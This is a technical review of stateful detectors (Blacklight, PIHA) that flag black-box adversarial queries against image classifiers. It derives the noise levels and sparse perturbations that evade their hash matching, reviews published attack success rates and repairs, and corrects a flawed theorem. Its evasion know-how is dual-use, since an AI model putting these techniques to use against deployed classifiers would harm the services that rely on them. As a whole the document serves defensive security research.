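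The published test also included no noise level between β = 0.005 and β = 0.05, where the formula predicts that matching fails. At β = 0.005, or 1.3 grey levels, two noisy copies of one picture should still share about 28 hashes. At β = 0.05, or 12.8 grey levels, they should share almost none, but the noise alone already stopped every attack at that level.

Shifting, rotating or enlarging each query didn't prevent detection either, but again one flagged query was enough to count as detection. If the attacker shifts a 32-pixel-wide picture only by whole pixels, a 10% limit allows at most three pixels in each direction, which gives 49 possible shifts. Any 50 queries therefore include at least two with the same shift, and Blacklight can match those two even if it can't recognise shifted pictures.

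Some attacks evaded detection more often when they were allowed larger perturbations. With a limit of 0.15 instead of 0.05, Blacklight detected 55% of HSJA runs and 75% of Boundary Attack runs on CIFAR-10. With a limit of 0.2, it detected 40% of each. A perturbation of that size averages about 50 grey levels, and Li and colleagues note that it can exceed the distance between two benign images. Lowering the match threshold allowed Blacklight to detect some of the runs it had missed, but also produced more false positives.

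The strongest attackers tailored their changes to the windows. When Li and colleagues turned off the secret offsets, attackers who had inferred the bin width and window length from rejections succeeded in up to 25% of runs on CIFAR-10 and 20% on ImageNet. With the offsets on, no attack succeeded, even when the attacker knew both settings exactly.

In that last case the queries got past the detector, but the attacks still failed. Li and colleagues explain that the added changes were so large that the classifier's answers no longer revealed the fine shape of the border between categories. That outcome depends on how well a particular attack tolerates disturbed answers, and the sparse changes used by Lee and colleagues show that a Boundary Attack can tolerate them. Feng and colleagues later broke both Blacklight and PIHA with adaptive attacks.

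Very short attacks give Blacklight fewer pairs of queries to compare. Li and colleagues simulated an ideal attacker who could compute exact gradients and needed only about three queries, and Blacklight detected 81% of those attacks. When they kept only ten queries from each recorded attack, Blacklight detected at least 91% of attacks for three of the five attack methods, but 48% for the Boundary Attack and 31% for the label-only noise attack. Ten queries picked from thousands are often far apart, so this may be a harder test than a real ten-query attack.

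An attacker can instead wait after each rejection until the operator clears the store. On CIFAR-10, HSJA needed an average of 1,092 waits, or about three years if the operator clears the store daily. It got only about one useful answer each time the store was cleared, as expected when nearly every query resembles the one before.

### PIHA

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) compares larger parts of the image and uses colour instead of raw pixel values. The name refers to perceptual image hashing, and Hooda and colleagues describe the procedure in four steps.

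PIHA first blurs the picture slightly, replacing each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one pixel, so the pixel itself counts for about 20% of the result. PIHA then converts the colours to hue, saturation and brightness, keeps only the hue (the position on the colour wheel), and adds up the hues in each block of 7 by 7 pixels. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 1,024 such blocks, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 16 complete ones with a strip left over.

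The last step is a local binary pattern. In its usual form, this compares each block with its eight neighbours and records a 1 for each neighbour whose sum is at least as large as the block's, and a 0 otherwise. The eight results form the block's code. The defense compares two pictures by counting the entries that differ between their codes.

PIHA keeps only the order of the two sums in each comparison, so the result changes where the sums are equal rather than at the edges of a fixed grid. Raising every hue in the picture by the same amount leaves all the comparisons unchanged, unless some hues pass the end of the scale. But two neighbouring blocks of blue sky may have almost equal sums, so very little noise can reverse their order. Each block's sum is used in its own code and in those of its neighbours, so changing one sum can alter up to nine codes, much as one changed value in Blacklight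 alters several windows.

### What averaging does to noise

Adding up a block reduces the influence of noise because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose that n values each receive independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation β. The variance of their sum is nβ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{n\beta^2}{n^2}=\frac{\beta^2}{n},\qquad \text{noise scale of the average}=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt n}.$$

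Averaging a block of 49 values shrinks the noise to a seventh. PIHA uses sums rather than averages, but the comparisons come out the same because multiplying every average by 49 preserves their order. Noise of 2.55 levels moves a single value across the edge of a 50-level bin 4.1% of the time, while the average of 49 such values would cross only 0.6% of the time.

The blur adds little to the noise reduction from averaging. It reduces independent noise in each pixel to 35% of its former scale, but neighbouring pixels then share some of the same noise, so averaging over the block cancels less of it. Without the conversion to hue, blurring and averaging would divide the noise by 7.9, compared with 7 for averaging alone.

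Let δ be the difference between the average hues of two neighbouring blocks, and let β now be the scale of independent noise in the hues. The noise in the difference has a scale of √2 β/7, so the comparison changes with probability

$$1-\Phi\Big(\frac{7\,\delta}{\sqrt2\,\beta}\Big).$$

This is 50% when the blocks are equal, 16% when they differ by 0.2β and 0.7% when they differ by 0.5β, so averaging protects all comparisons except those between blocks of nearly the same hue.

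None of this cancellation occurs if the changes within a block are the same. Raising all 49 values by 2.5 raises their average by 2.5. For noise with a correlation of ρ between every two values in the block, the scale of the average is

$$\beta\sqrt{\frac1n+\rho\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)} .$$

With n = 49, averaging leaves 14% of the noise if it is uncorrelated, 34% if the correlation is 0.1, and all of it if the correlation is perfect. A change shared by neighbouring blocks drops out of PIHA's comparison, but averaging offers no protection when one block's average rises and the next one's falls.

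The conversion to hue magnifies noise in dull colours. Where red is the strongest colour in a pixel, the usual formula gives the hue in degrees as 60 times the difference between green and blue, divided by the difference between the strongest and weakest colours. If the strongest and weakest differ by 100 levels, with blue the weakest, one extra level of green shifts the hue by 0.6 degrees. If they differ by only 5 levels, it shifts the hue by 12 degrees. Hue also wraps around at red, so 359 degrees and 1 degree look alike but are far apart as numbers. Noise in a red area can move pixels from one end of the scale to the other, which changes a block's sum far more than its appearance.

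## Measured evasion and what larger perturbations cost the attacker

The formula for shared hashes predicts that default Blacklight reaches its half-match point at noise of 2.1 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on ImageNet. In published tests, detection also fails at noise levels that people hardly notice, but the noise that got past Blacklight was two to five times higher than predicted. Two papers report conflicting results on whether the same attack works.

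### Detection curves for single noisy copies

Hooda and colleagues measured how often Blacklight and PIHA recognise a single noisy copy of a picture. They calculated false positive rates on a million random pictures from ImageNet and another million from TinyImages, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. For PIHA on ImageNet, the computation was so slow that they used only 100,000 pictures and extrapolated. To measure detection rates, they added normally distributed noise to 100 pictures, using four noise scales in each setting. They then varied the match threshold to plot a curve of detection against false positives for each scale.

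On every curve, a higher detection rate came with a higher false positive rate, and more noise increased the false positive rate at the same detection rate. PIHA reached higher detection rates than Blacklight on TinyImages, but both did poorly on ImageNet once β exceeded 0.01. With only 100 pictures, a detection rate can have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so small gaps between curves are weak evidence of a real difference.

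The paper gives β without a unit, although it says that both defenses take grey levels from 0 to 255. The scale for β is almost certainly 0 to 1, on which 0.01 is 2.55 grey levels. If 0.01 meant a hundredth of a grey level, the noise would change about one code in 6,000, and an ImageNet copy would keep 49.6 of its 50 hashes on average. Ten times as much noise would still leave 46. The same six researchers wrote the attack paper of Feng and colleagues, which limits perturbations to 0.05, a figure that makes sense only on a scale from 0 to 1.

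In these units the predicted half-match points are 0.008 for TinyImages, where the window length is 20, and 0.0035 for ImageNet, where it is 50. At its default threshold, Blacklight should miss nearly all ImageNet copies at β = 0.01. The curves also cover looser thresholds, and a defense that required only three shared hashes would catch most of these copies, since each still shares about 6 with its original. At β = 0.02 the expected number of shared hashes is 0.7, and about half of the copies share none, so no threshold can catch that half without also flagging unrelated pictures. A TinyImages copy at β = 0.02 still shares about 9 hashes, and detection should fail this way only near β = 0.05. These predictions fit the finding that detection on ImageNet suffers beyond β = 0.01.

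PIHA's advantage may come from its block sums, although that is a conjecture. The added noise was independent from pixel to pixel, so the curves give little evidence of how PIHA responds to changes that neighbouring pixels share.

### Complete attacks on the defenses

An attacker gets one answer from a noisy copy that avoids a match, but a complete attack may need thousands. Besides noisy copies, many attacks produce other near-copies by taking small steps and by repeatedly halving a distance to find the border between two categories. The answers must also remain useful for finding an adversarial example.

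In 2023, Feng and colleagues ran six complete attacks against Blacklight and PIHA on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a collection of faces. They also attacked IIoT-SDA, a defense for a malware classifier, and the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10. Each test used 100 inputs and allowed 100,000 queries per input, and image perturbations could not exceed 0.05.

The standard attacks had a 0% success rate against default Blacklight on all three image collections. PIHA stopped most of them too, but the score-based noise attack of Ilyas and colleagues succeeded on 14% of ImageNet pictures and 39% of faces. Versions adapted to the defense succeeded far more often, because an attacker can learn from rejections which perturbation scale escapes a match. The table gives their success rates, with the average number of queries in successful runs in brackets. Square Attack, which changes random square patches,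 is the only one missing from Blacklight's main tests.

| Adapted attack | Goal | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | PIHA, CIFAR-10 | PIHA, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise attack, scores | Chosen category | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) | 83% (1,646) | 92% (8,578) |
| Square Attack | Any wrong category | 93% (218) | 84% (173) | 99% (191) | 87% (203) |
| HSJA | Chosen category | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) | 76% (2,811) | 91% (29,998) |
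| QEBA | Chosen category | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) | 95% (1,384) | 96% (22,947) |
| SurFree | Any wrong category | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) | 67% (155) | 100% (1,892) |
| Boundary Attack | Any wrong category | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) | 90% (915) | 46% (1,278) |

Repeating the experiment against Blacklight with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images gave attack success rates from 83% to 99%, so the results do not depend on a lucky sample.

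The 0% for standard attacks comes from a rule that ended each run at its first rejection. When SurFree was allowed to continue, it succeeded on 79% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 71% of ImageNet pictures without adapting its perturbation scale. The noise attack, HSJA and QEBA still failed every time. Feng and colleagues think this is because these three attacks estimate gradients from many close copies.

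The other two defenses also failed. Against the 2019 detector, unadapted attacks succeeded on at least 98% of pictures if the attacker had 2 to 21 accounts, depending on the attack. The malware defense let one unadapted attack through 91% of the time, and four of the six adapted attacks succeeded in at least 98% of runs.

Blacklight made some attacks more expensive. The noise attack on CIFAR-10 needed about 900 queries without a defense and about 1,500 with Blacklight. At prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, which Feng and colleagues took from commercial services, the roughly 600 extra queries cost less than a dollar. The largest extra cost they found was about $18, for HSJA on ImageNet.

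An operator can still notice attacks that succeed, because an attacker who learns from rejections has to cause some, and the operator can see them. Li and colleagues counted an attack as detected after a single flag, so the same attack could count as detected in their paper and as successful in Feng and colleagues' paper. For an operator who only rejects queries, the success rate is the more relevant measure.

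### How much noise gets past Blacklight

Lee and colleagues ran adapted versions of the Boundary Attack and HSJA against default Blacklight and reported the final noise settings for each. The Boundary Attack used normally distributed noise with a scale of 4.0 grey levels on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet. HSJA used uniform noise of up to 6.5 levels in either direction on CIFAR-10 and 8.1 on ImageNet.

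The crossing formula divides the mean size of the shift by the bin width to get the chance of a code change, and the results are similar for the two kinds of noise. On CIFAR-10 the chance is 6.4% for normal noise and 6.5% for uniform noise, and on ImageNet it is 7.5% and 8.1%. The comparison is consistent with the formula, but it does not show that mean size is the right measure, because the standard deviations agree about as closely.

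The absolute figures fit less well.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Window length w | 20 | 50 |
| Predicted half-match point, grey levels | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Measured noise for the Boundary Attack, grey levels | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Measured noise divided by prediction | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| Predicted shared hashes at the measured noise | 13 | 1 |

The formula also predicts that ImageNet needs less than half as much noise as CIFAR-10 because its windows are longer, but the measurements show slightly more.

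Neither paper explains the gap, but part of it may arise because the numbers measure different things. At the half-match point, Blacklight still flags about half of the copies, while an attacker would want it to flag very few. For a target of 1% flagged, the same formula gives about 3.4 levels for CIFAR-10, close to the measured 4.0, but only 1.3 for ImageNet.

Smooth pictures could account for much of the rest, since flat windows still match more often after noise is added if the grid has no random offsets. The half-match point would be 6.7 levels for w = 20 and 5.6 for w = 50 if pictures were made entirely of flat windows with evenly spread grey levels. The measured figures lie between these and the predictions for unrelated positions. ImageNet is closer to the flat-window figures, which would make sense because neighbouring pixels usually differ less in a large photograph than in a 32-pixel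 thumbnail. This explanation works only if the copy of Blacklight that Lee and colleagues tested had no separate offset for each pixel.

The measured noise scales were enough for evasion, but smaller ones might also have worked. In Feng and colleagues' HSJA runs on ImageNet, half of which succeeded, the noise limits correspond to between 1.0 and 3.3 grey levels per value, if they are Euclidean lengths on the scale from 0 to 1. Noise well below 4.7 levels can therefore get enough queries past Blacklight on ImageNet.

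### Two papers disagree about HSJA

Feng and colleagues found that adapted HSJA succeeded against default Blacklight on 82% of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, and on 86% when they repeated the test with 1,000. Lee and colleagues tried the same combination on 20 pictures and had no success. For the Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 98% in Feng and colleagues' tests and 0% in Lee and colleagues'.

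Chance cannot explain this difference, because if the true success rate were 82%, the probability of 20 failures in a row would be about 10^−15. The query limits don't explain it either. Lee and colleagues allowed 50,000 queries and Feng and colleagues allowed 100,000, but the successful HSJA runs needed 1,615 queries on average, so at most about 3% of them can have taken more than 50,000.

The amount of noise is also an unlikely cause. On CIFAR-10, the limits that Feng and colleagues set for HSJA correspond to 4.6 to 9.2 grey levels per value. The noise in the other paper had a standard deviation of 3.8 levels, so the attack that failed used less noise than the one that worked.

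A difference in the attacks' goals is a better explanation. Feng and colleagues required HSJA to produce a randomly chosen wrong category with a root-mean-square change of at most 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. Lee and colleagues required an adversarial example within the query limit, but they state neither the allowed perturbation in this test nor whether the attacker had to reach a particular category. They report that, without a defense, HSJA needs 20,000 to 24,000 queries and the Boundary Attack 30,000 to 35,000, roughly ten times what Feng and colleagues report for the adapted attacks against Blacklight. A much stricter perturbation limit would produce such a difference, and noisy queries would make a strict limit especially hard to meet. The classifiers and the attack software also differed, and either could have contributed.

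The two papers' ImageNet results are compatible. HSJA succeeded on 50% of pictures in one paper and 35% in the other, while the Boundary Attack succeeded on 38% and 55%, respectively. The smaller sample had only 20 pictures, so gaps of this size can easily arise by chance.

The higher CIFAR-10 figures deserve more weight when judging Blacklight's security. An attack that works on hundreds of images proves that the defense has a weakness, but a failed attack may only have been badly tuned or had a harder task. The zero is also surprising given another result by Lee and colleagues, whose Boundary Attack with sparse changes evaded Blacklight.

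### What noise does to a gradient estimate

Noise that avoids a match also makes the answers less informative. Let f be the score that the attacker wants to raise. The estimate of Ilyas and colleagues compares the scores of noisy copies, and its average over all possible draws of noise is the gradient of a smoothed function,

$$f_\beta(x)=\mathbb E\big[f(x+\beta u)\big],$$

where u is drawn as in that estimate. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work on optimization, describes the estimator as unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed function. It is generally biased for the gradient of f itself, and more queries cannot remove that bias.

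The survey credits the method's analysis to Nesterov and Spokoiny. The bound appears in the 2011 preprint by Nesterov (2011), *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*. Suppose that the gradient of f changes by at most L per unit of distance, and let d be the number of pixel values. Then

$$\lVert\nabla f_\beta(x)-\nabla f(x)\rVert\le\frac{\beta}{2}\,L\,(d+3)^{3/2}.$$

If the second derivatives also change gradually, by at most M per unit of distance, a second bound holds:

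$$\lVert\nabla f_\beta(x)-\nabla f(x)\rVert\le\frac{\beta^2}{6}\,M\,(d+4)^2 .$$

Doubling the noise doubles the limit in the first formula and quadruples it in the second.

The first bound is very loose for images. The gradient of the smoothed function is the average of the gradients at the noisy copies, and a copy lies at most β√d from the original on average. This immediately gives

$$\lVert\nabla f_\beta(x)-\nabla f(x)\rVert\le\sqrt d\,L\,\beta ,$$

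the form that Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, use. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the factor in front of Lβ falls from about 85,000 to 55. Neither version gives an actual error for the classifiers in these tests. They are mostly ResNets, a common type of neural network whose slopes jump at certain points, so strictly speaking no finite L exists.

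An example shows which information the attacker loses. Suppose that, along some direction, the score rises and falls in regular waves of length λ. Smoothing multiplies the slope of the waves by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\beta^2/\lambda^2}.$$

Waves in the score that are 20 times as long as β keep 95% of their slope, those five times as long keep 45%, and those twice as long keep less than 1%. The noise therefore erases the fine shape of the score and leaves its broad trends. This hurts an attacker who has to trace a finely curved border much more than one who can reach the wrong category by following a broad trend.

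The gradient estimate also has an error that does not depend on the noise scale. Even if f were perfectly linear, an estimate from n pairs of queries would have a mean squared error of (d + 1)/n times the squared length of the gradient. With 50 pairs on a CIFAR-10 image, the error would be nearly eight times as long as the gradient. Berahas and colleagues conclude that the number of random directions needed for an accurate estimate grows at least in proportion to d. The attack can use fewer directions because random errors partly cancel over many steps. A bias that points the same way at each step does not cancel, so it can matter even when it is much smaller than the random error.

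Very weak noise is not always best either. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), which introduced HSJA, measured the angle between estimated and true gradients at noise scales from 0.01 to 100 times the recommended value. On average, the recommended scale gave the closest agreement. HSJA receives only labels, and if the current image lies slightly off the border between two categories, copies with very weak noise all get the same label.

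The recommended scale is proportional to the distance between the current image and the original, so it shrinks as the attack progresses, but the noise needed to avoid a match does not shrink. Evasion may therefore hinder such an attack only a little at first and much more near the end, when the attack needs fine adjustments. This may be one reason why the limit on the final perturbation matters so much in the disagreement over HSJA.

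### Measured losses from larger noise

Hooda and colleagues estimated gradients at several noise scales, moved the image in the estimated direction, and measured how much the classifier's loss rose. The loss grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the right answer. At any given false positive rate, larger noise lowered the detection rate, but it also raised the loss less. They conclude that a gradient estimated with larger noise is strictly worse for the attacker.

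That conclusion holds for a gradient estimate that the attacker already has. But weak noise may not be the best choice against a defense that rejects queries, because a rejected query contributes nothing to an estimate. The best noise scale balances the number of answered queries against how much each answer improves the estimate. A smaller rise in loss per step also may not stop an attack, since the attacker can take more steps.

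On CIFAR-10, the adapted noise attack of Feng and colleagues used noise of at least 0.05, or about 13 grey levels, which is six times the predicted half-match point. At that scale a copy should share less than one hash with its original, and the attack still succeeded on 99% of pictures. Li and colleagues, however, found that noise of 0.05 stopped every attack they tried.

The different uses of noise help reconcile the two results. Li and colleagues added noise to queries as a disguise but used each answer as if it belonged to the image without noise, so the noise made the answers wrong. In the noise attack, the attacker uses the random changes in the calculation, so making them larger harms the attack only through bias from smoothing. The effect of a given amount of noise therefore depends on the attack, and a defender cannot infer from one failed disguise that all attacks fail at that scale.

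### A theorem that fails for weak noise

Hooda and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the smaller rise in loss. Their Theorem 4.1 takes k random directions, each a list of independent normal numbers with standard deviation β, and writes them as the rows of a matrix G. The product of G with the true gradient ∇ stands for the estimated gradient. For an error ε between 0 and 1, the theorem as printed says that

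$$P\big[(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\nabla\rVert\le\lVert G\nabla\rVert\le(1+\varepsilon)\lVert\nabla\rVert\big]\;\ge\;1-2\exp\Big(-k-\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2\beta^2}\Big).$$

The right-hand side falls as β grows, which they interpret as a decline in the quality of the estimate.

The inequality cannot be true for small β. As β approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches 1, so the length of G∇ should almost certainly be close to that of the gradient. But every entry of G is proportional to β, so G∇ shrinks to nothing. More precisely, its squared length is

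$$\lVert G\nabla\rVert^2=\beta^2\,\lVert\nabla\rVert^2\,\chi^2_k ,$$

where χ²_k is the sum of the squares of k independent normal numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and has mean k.

For k = 50, β = 0.01 and ε = 0.5, the typical length of G∇ is 7% of the gradient's length. According to the theorem, the length of G∇ is between 50% and 150% of the gradient's length with a probability within 10^−3000 of 1, but the true probability is below 10^−480.

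The mistake is in the supporting lemma, which has to bound the probability that the squared length is too large or too small. The proof bounds the probability that it is too large, then doubles that bound as if being too small were no more likely. But when β is small, the squared length is almost certain to be too small. A later line also changes the sign of k without justification.

The obvious repair is to divide by the noise scale, as the actual attack does. The squared length of G∇/(β√k) is the squared length of the gradient times χ²_k/k, which has mean 1. For ε between 0 and 1, a standard bound for such sums gives

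$$P\left[\left|\frac{\lVert G\nabla\rVert^2}{k\beta^2\lVert\nabla\rVert^2}-1\right|>\varepsilon\right]\le 2\exp\Big(-\frac{k(\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon^3)}{4}\Big).$$

This bound does not contain β. The theorem multiplies the directions by the exact gradient at x, which treats the score as linear, and for a linear score the size of the noise does not affect a properly scaled estimate. The theorem therefore cannot explain why larger noise gave worse directions in the experiment. The more likely cause is curvature in the score, which the smoothing bounds take into account.

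## Repairs to the grid and alternatives to exact matching

Attackers who adapt their noise get past Blacklight with a few grey levels, so a repair has to raise that figure or make it irrelevant. Suppose that the defense flags a query if at least a share θ of its hashes match those of one stored query. A noisy copy keeps a share of about (1 − 0.80 β/q)^w of its hashes. Setting this equal to θ gives the noise at which matching starts to fail:

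$$\beta_\theta\approx 1.25\,q\,\big(1-\theta^{1/w}\big)\approx 1.25\,\frac{q}{w}\,\ln\frac{1}{\theta}.$$

With Blacklight's defaults on CIFAR-10 (q = 50, w = 20, θ = 0.5), an attacker needs noise of 2.1 grey levels to avoid a match. The defender can raise this level by widening the bins, shortening the windows or lowering the required share of matching hashes, but each change also makes benign pictures match more often.

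### Changing Blacklight's settings

Feng and colleagues lowered the share of hashes that must match from 50% to 30%. Their paper states the threshold as the share that may differ, so there it rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The formula predicts that the attacker then needs 3.7 levels of noise instead of 2.1. The false positive rate on about a million TinyImages pictures rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adapted attack still succeeded on more than 63% of pictures. The attackers learned from the rejections to space their queries further apart.

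Lowering θ further would not help much, because it enters the formula only through a logarithm. Even a defense that flagged a query for a single shared hash out of 50 would start to fail at about 11 levels of noise on CIFAR-10. The adapted noise attack used noise of at least 13 levels and succeeded on 99% of pictures in that dataset.

In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues changed the bin width q and the window length w. The caption of their results table gives the order of the column labels as (w, q), but this must be a slip for (q, w). According to the caption, the five settings include the default, and the CIFAR-10 default of q = 50 and w = 20 appears only if the first label, (50, 20), is read as (q, w). The first column also matches the paper's main results for default Blacklight, except that it lists 86% for QEBA instead of 98%. The table below uses the corrected order.

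| | q = 50, w = 20 (default) | q = 20, w = 20 | q = 50, w = 50 | q = 100, w = 20 | q = 50, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted half-match point, grey levels | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Noise attack, scores | 99% | 97% | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Square Attack | 93% | 93% | 97% | 94% | 93% |
| HSJA | 82% | 88% | 91% | 89% | 85% |
| QEBA | 86% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| SurFree | 81% | 99% | 97% | 81% | 80% |
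| Boundary Attack | 98% | 94% | 89% | 99% | 99% |

Widening the bins from 20 to 100 levels lowered SurFree's success rate by 18 percentage points and no other attack's by more than four. One reason the drops were not larger is that Feng and colleagues reset the match threshold for each setting to keep the false positive rate at 0.2%. With wider bins, the defense must therefore require more matching hashes, which offsets part of the gain.

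The formula implies that only the ratio q/w matters, and the query counts partly support this. The two settings with a ratio of 1 gave almost the same results. Successful Boundary Attacks took about 1,800 queries under both, compared with about 3,300 under each of the other three settings, and SurFree took 186 and 189 queries, compared with 142 to 145. But results did not visibly differ between ratios of 2.5 and 5, and no change in settings had much effect on the noise attack or Square Attack.

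Running Blacklight and PIHA together worked little better than running the stronger of the two alone. On CIFAR-10, the adapted attacks still succeeded on 63% to 95% of pictures. The combination lowered the success rate of HSJA by nine percentage points and that of the other attacks by at most four. A perturbation that gets past the stricter defense usually gets past the other too, and the combination produces the false alarms of both.

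Feng and colleagues also replaced Blacklight's hashes with two widely used perceptual hashes, PHash and Facebook's PDQ. Both describe a picture's broad pattern of light and dark with a short list of bits, each recording whether one component of that pattern is above or below the median. Small noise flips only the bits whose components are close to the median, and the defense counts how many bits differ, so a single flipped bit cannot prevent a match. The adapted noise attack still succeeded on 99% of pictures against PHash and 96% against PDQ. Services use these hashes to recognise pictures after compression or resizing, but it is much harder to withstand an attacker who can choose the noise and watch for rejections.

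### Bins of 80 levels

Lee and colleagues chose q = 80 for their own detector and measured how much noise the adapted attacks needed to evade its similarity test. The table gives this noise in grey levels. For HSJA, the figure is the largest change in either direction under uniform noise. For the Boundary Attack, it is the standard deviation of normal noise.

| | HSJA, CIFAR-10 | HSJA, ImageNet | Boundary Attack, CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack, ImageNet |
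|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, q = 50 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| New detector, plain rounding, q = 80 | 14.9 | 20.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| New detector, randomized rounding, q = 80 | 13.7 | 17.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |

With plain rounding, the attacks needed 1.9 to 2.5 times as much noise as against Blacklight. The bins were only 1.6 times as wide, so other differences must have contributed. Blacklight counts matches with one earlier query at a time, whereas the new detector compares a query's windows with a pool of windows from many earlier queries. A window that no longer matches one noisy copy may still match another in the pool.

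None of the adapted attacks produced an adversarial example within 50,000 queries. The CIFAR-10 result provides little evidence that the wider bins help, because the same attacks also failed against default Blacklight in this test. On ImageNet, HSJA's success rate fell from 35% with default Blacklight to 0% with the wider bins, and the Boundary Attack's fell from 55% to 0%. With 20 pictures per test, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

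Lee and colleagues did not run the adapted noise attack. That attack works with noise of 13 levels, well above the 8 or 9 that the Boundary Attack needed here.

### What a secret offset protects

A secret random offset leaves the average crossing probability, and with it β_θ, unchanged. It protects only against attackers who aim at the edges.

When q = 50, in a window of 20 values spread evenly within their bins, the value closest to a bin edge is on average 1.2 levels away. An attacker who knew the edges could break the window's match by changing that one value by a level or two. An attacker who didn't know them would have to move a value a full bin width, or 50 levels, to be certain of crossing an edge.

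The second option is affordable, and it is how Lee and colleagues built the sparse changes that evaded Blacklight. They divided the picture into consecutive blocks of w values, picked one value at random in each block, and raised or lowered it by q. Spread over the whole picture, the root-mean-square change is

$$\frac{q}{\sqrt w},$$

which is 11.2 levels for q = 50 and w = 20, and 7.1 levels for w = 50. Both figures are below the limit of about 13 levels that many of the published tests allow. A sliding window usually overlaps two blocks and misses both changed values about one time in six, so a copy should still share about 8 of its 50 hashes with the original, far below Blacklight's threshold.

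Lee and colleagues found that a change of q/2 also worked about 65% of the time. If positions are uniform, such a change crosses an edge only half the time. The same calculation then gives about 27 matching hashes, close to the threshold of 25, so one would expect a mixed result.

An offset also cannot hide which queries the defense rejects. The adapted attacks depend only on how much noise escapes rejection, which the attacker can measure by sending batches of queries at different noise levels. Feng and colleagues considered hiding the rejections by answering flagged queries with random labels or noisy scores, but they point out that an attacker could tell real answers from random ones by analysing their distribution. With random labels, someone who submitted the same unaltered image twice might also receive a wrong label.

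### Salted randomized quantization

Lee and colleagues introduced randomness into the rounding itself and called the method salted randomized quantization. For a pixel value x_i, the published formula for the code is

$$\left\lfloor\frac{(x_i+s)\bmod N}{q}\right\rfloor+B_i ,\qquad P(B_i=1)=\frac1w\cdot\frac{x_i\bmod q}{q}.$$

N is the maximum brightness value. The secret salt s, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, should hide the bin edges. B_i is either 0 or 1 and occasionally moves a value up to the next code.

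As printed, the salt is always below 1, so it has no effect on whole grey levels. With q = 80, the highest level in the lowest bin is 79, and 79 + s stays below 80. The salt could move a value into another bin only if the service accepted fractional levels, and then only if the value was less than one level below an edge. A salt drawn from 0 to 80 would work as a secret offset, so the printed range may be an error, or the program may use a different scale. Even with the wider range, a single salt for the whole picture would hide less than Blacklight's separate offset for each position, because an attacker who located one edge would know all the others.

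Random rounding could make the code change gradually instead of jumping at a bin edge if a value moved up with probability (x mod q)/q, without the factor 1/w. Level 79 would get code 1 almost every time and would nearly always match level 80. But level 40, in the middle of the bin, would get code 0 or 1 with equal probability, so two submissions of the same picture would disagree at such values half the time. Averaged over the bin, identical values would get the same code two times in three, and the codes for two identical windows of 20 values would match only about 3 times in 10,000.

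The factor 1/w prevents this but also removes most of the benefit at the edges. With w = 20, level 79 moves up about 5% of the time, so levels 79 and 80 still have different codes about 95% of the time, compared with 100% under plain rounding.

If the defender draws B_i afresh for each query, as the formula suggests, the remaining randomness changes a value's code between two submissions of the same picture 4.8% of the time. About 37% of the windows then match, and this share is practically the same for any window length. Under plain rounding with q = 80, an attacker would have to add noise of about 4.8 levels to lower the share as much.

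In all four tests, the attackers needed 2% to 11% less noise with the randomized method than with plain rounding. Lee and colleagues interpret this as protection because random disagreements make some queries look dissimilar during the attacker's probing, so the attacker settles on a noise level too low to evade detection later. That may well happen, but no attack succeeded against plain rounding with q = 80 either, so the test cannot show that the randomness added any security.

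### Several grids at once

A different repair is to add a second grid whose edges lie halfway between those of the first. If an edge e of the first grid separates two values less than q/2 apart, both values lie within q/2 of e. They then fall in the same bin of the second grid, which runs from e − q/2 to e + q/2. Two values less than q/2 apart therefore always share a code on at least one grid.

For values a distance t apart and a random position, the chance of a match on at least one grid is

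$$\min\Big(1,\;2-\frac{2t}{q}\Big)\qquad\text{for } t\le q .$$

When q = 50, changes of up to 24 levels therefore never separate two values on both grids. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 levels would have to change a value by more than five standard deviations to do so, and the chance of evasion falls from 8% to less than one in a million.

The guarantee does not extend to a whole window. All of its values have to match on the same grid, since the hash covers them together. If one value crosses an edge of the first grid and another crosses an edge of the second, both hashes change. For weak noise, a value crosses an edge of one particular grid with probability p and an edge of either with probability 2p, so the chance that a window matches on at least one grid is

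$$2(1-p)^w-(1-2p)^w .$$

At β = 2.55 and q = 50, the second grid raises the share of matching windows from 44% to 69% for w = 20, and from 13% to 24% for w = 50. The half-match point for w = 20 rises from 2.1 levels to 3.8. Lowering the required share of hashes to 30% gives about the same gain.

Using more grids can restore the guarantee of a match when changes are small. With m evenly shifted grids, their combined edges are q/m apart, so a value that changes by less than q/m can cross an edge of at most one grid. Such changes to a window of w values can prevent a match on at most w grids, so a defender who uses w + 1 grids still gets at least one match. For w = 20 and q = 50, this takes 21 grids and covers changes of up to about 2.4 levels in every value. For w = 50 and the same q, it takes 51 grids and covers changes of just under one level.

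The defense must store and look up 21 or 51 times as many hashes, for a limit that attackers already exceed. False matches also become more common, mainly in flat areas. If two pictures each contain a patch of a single random grey level, the patches match 18% of the time on one grid, 27% on two, and just over a third of the time on 21.

### Checking neighbouring bins

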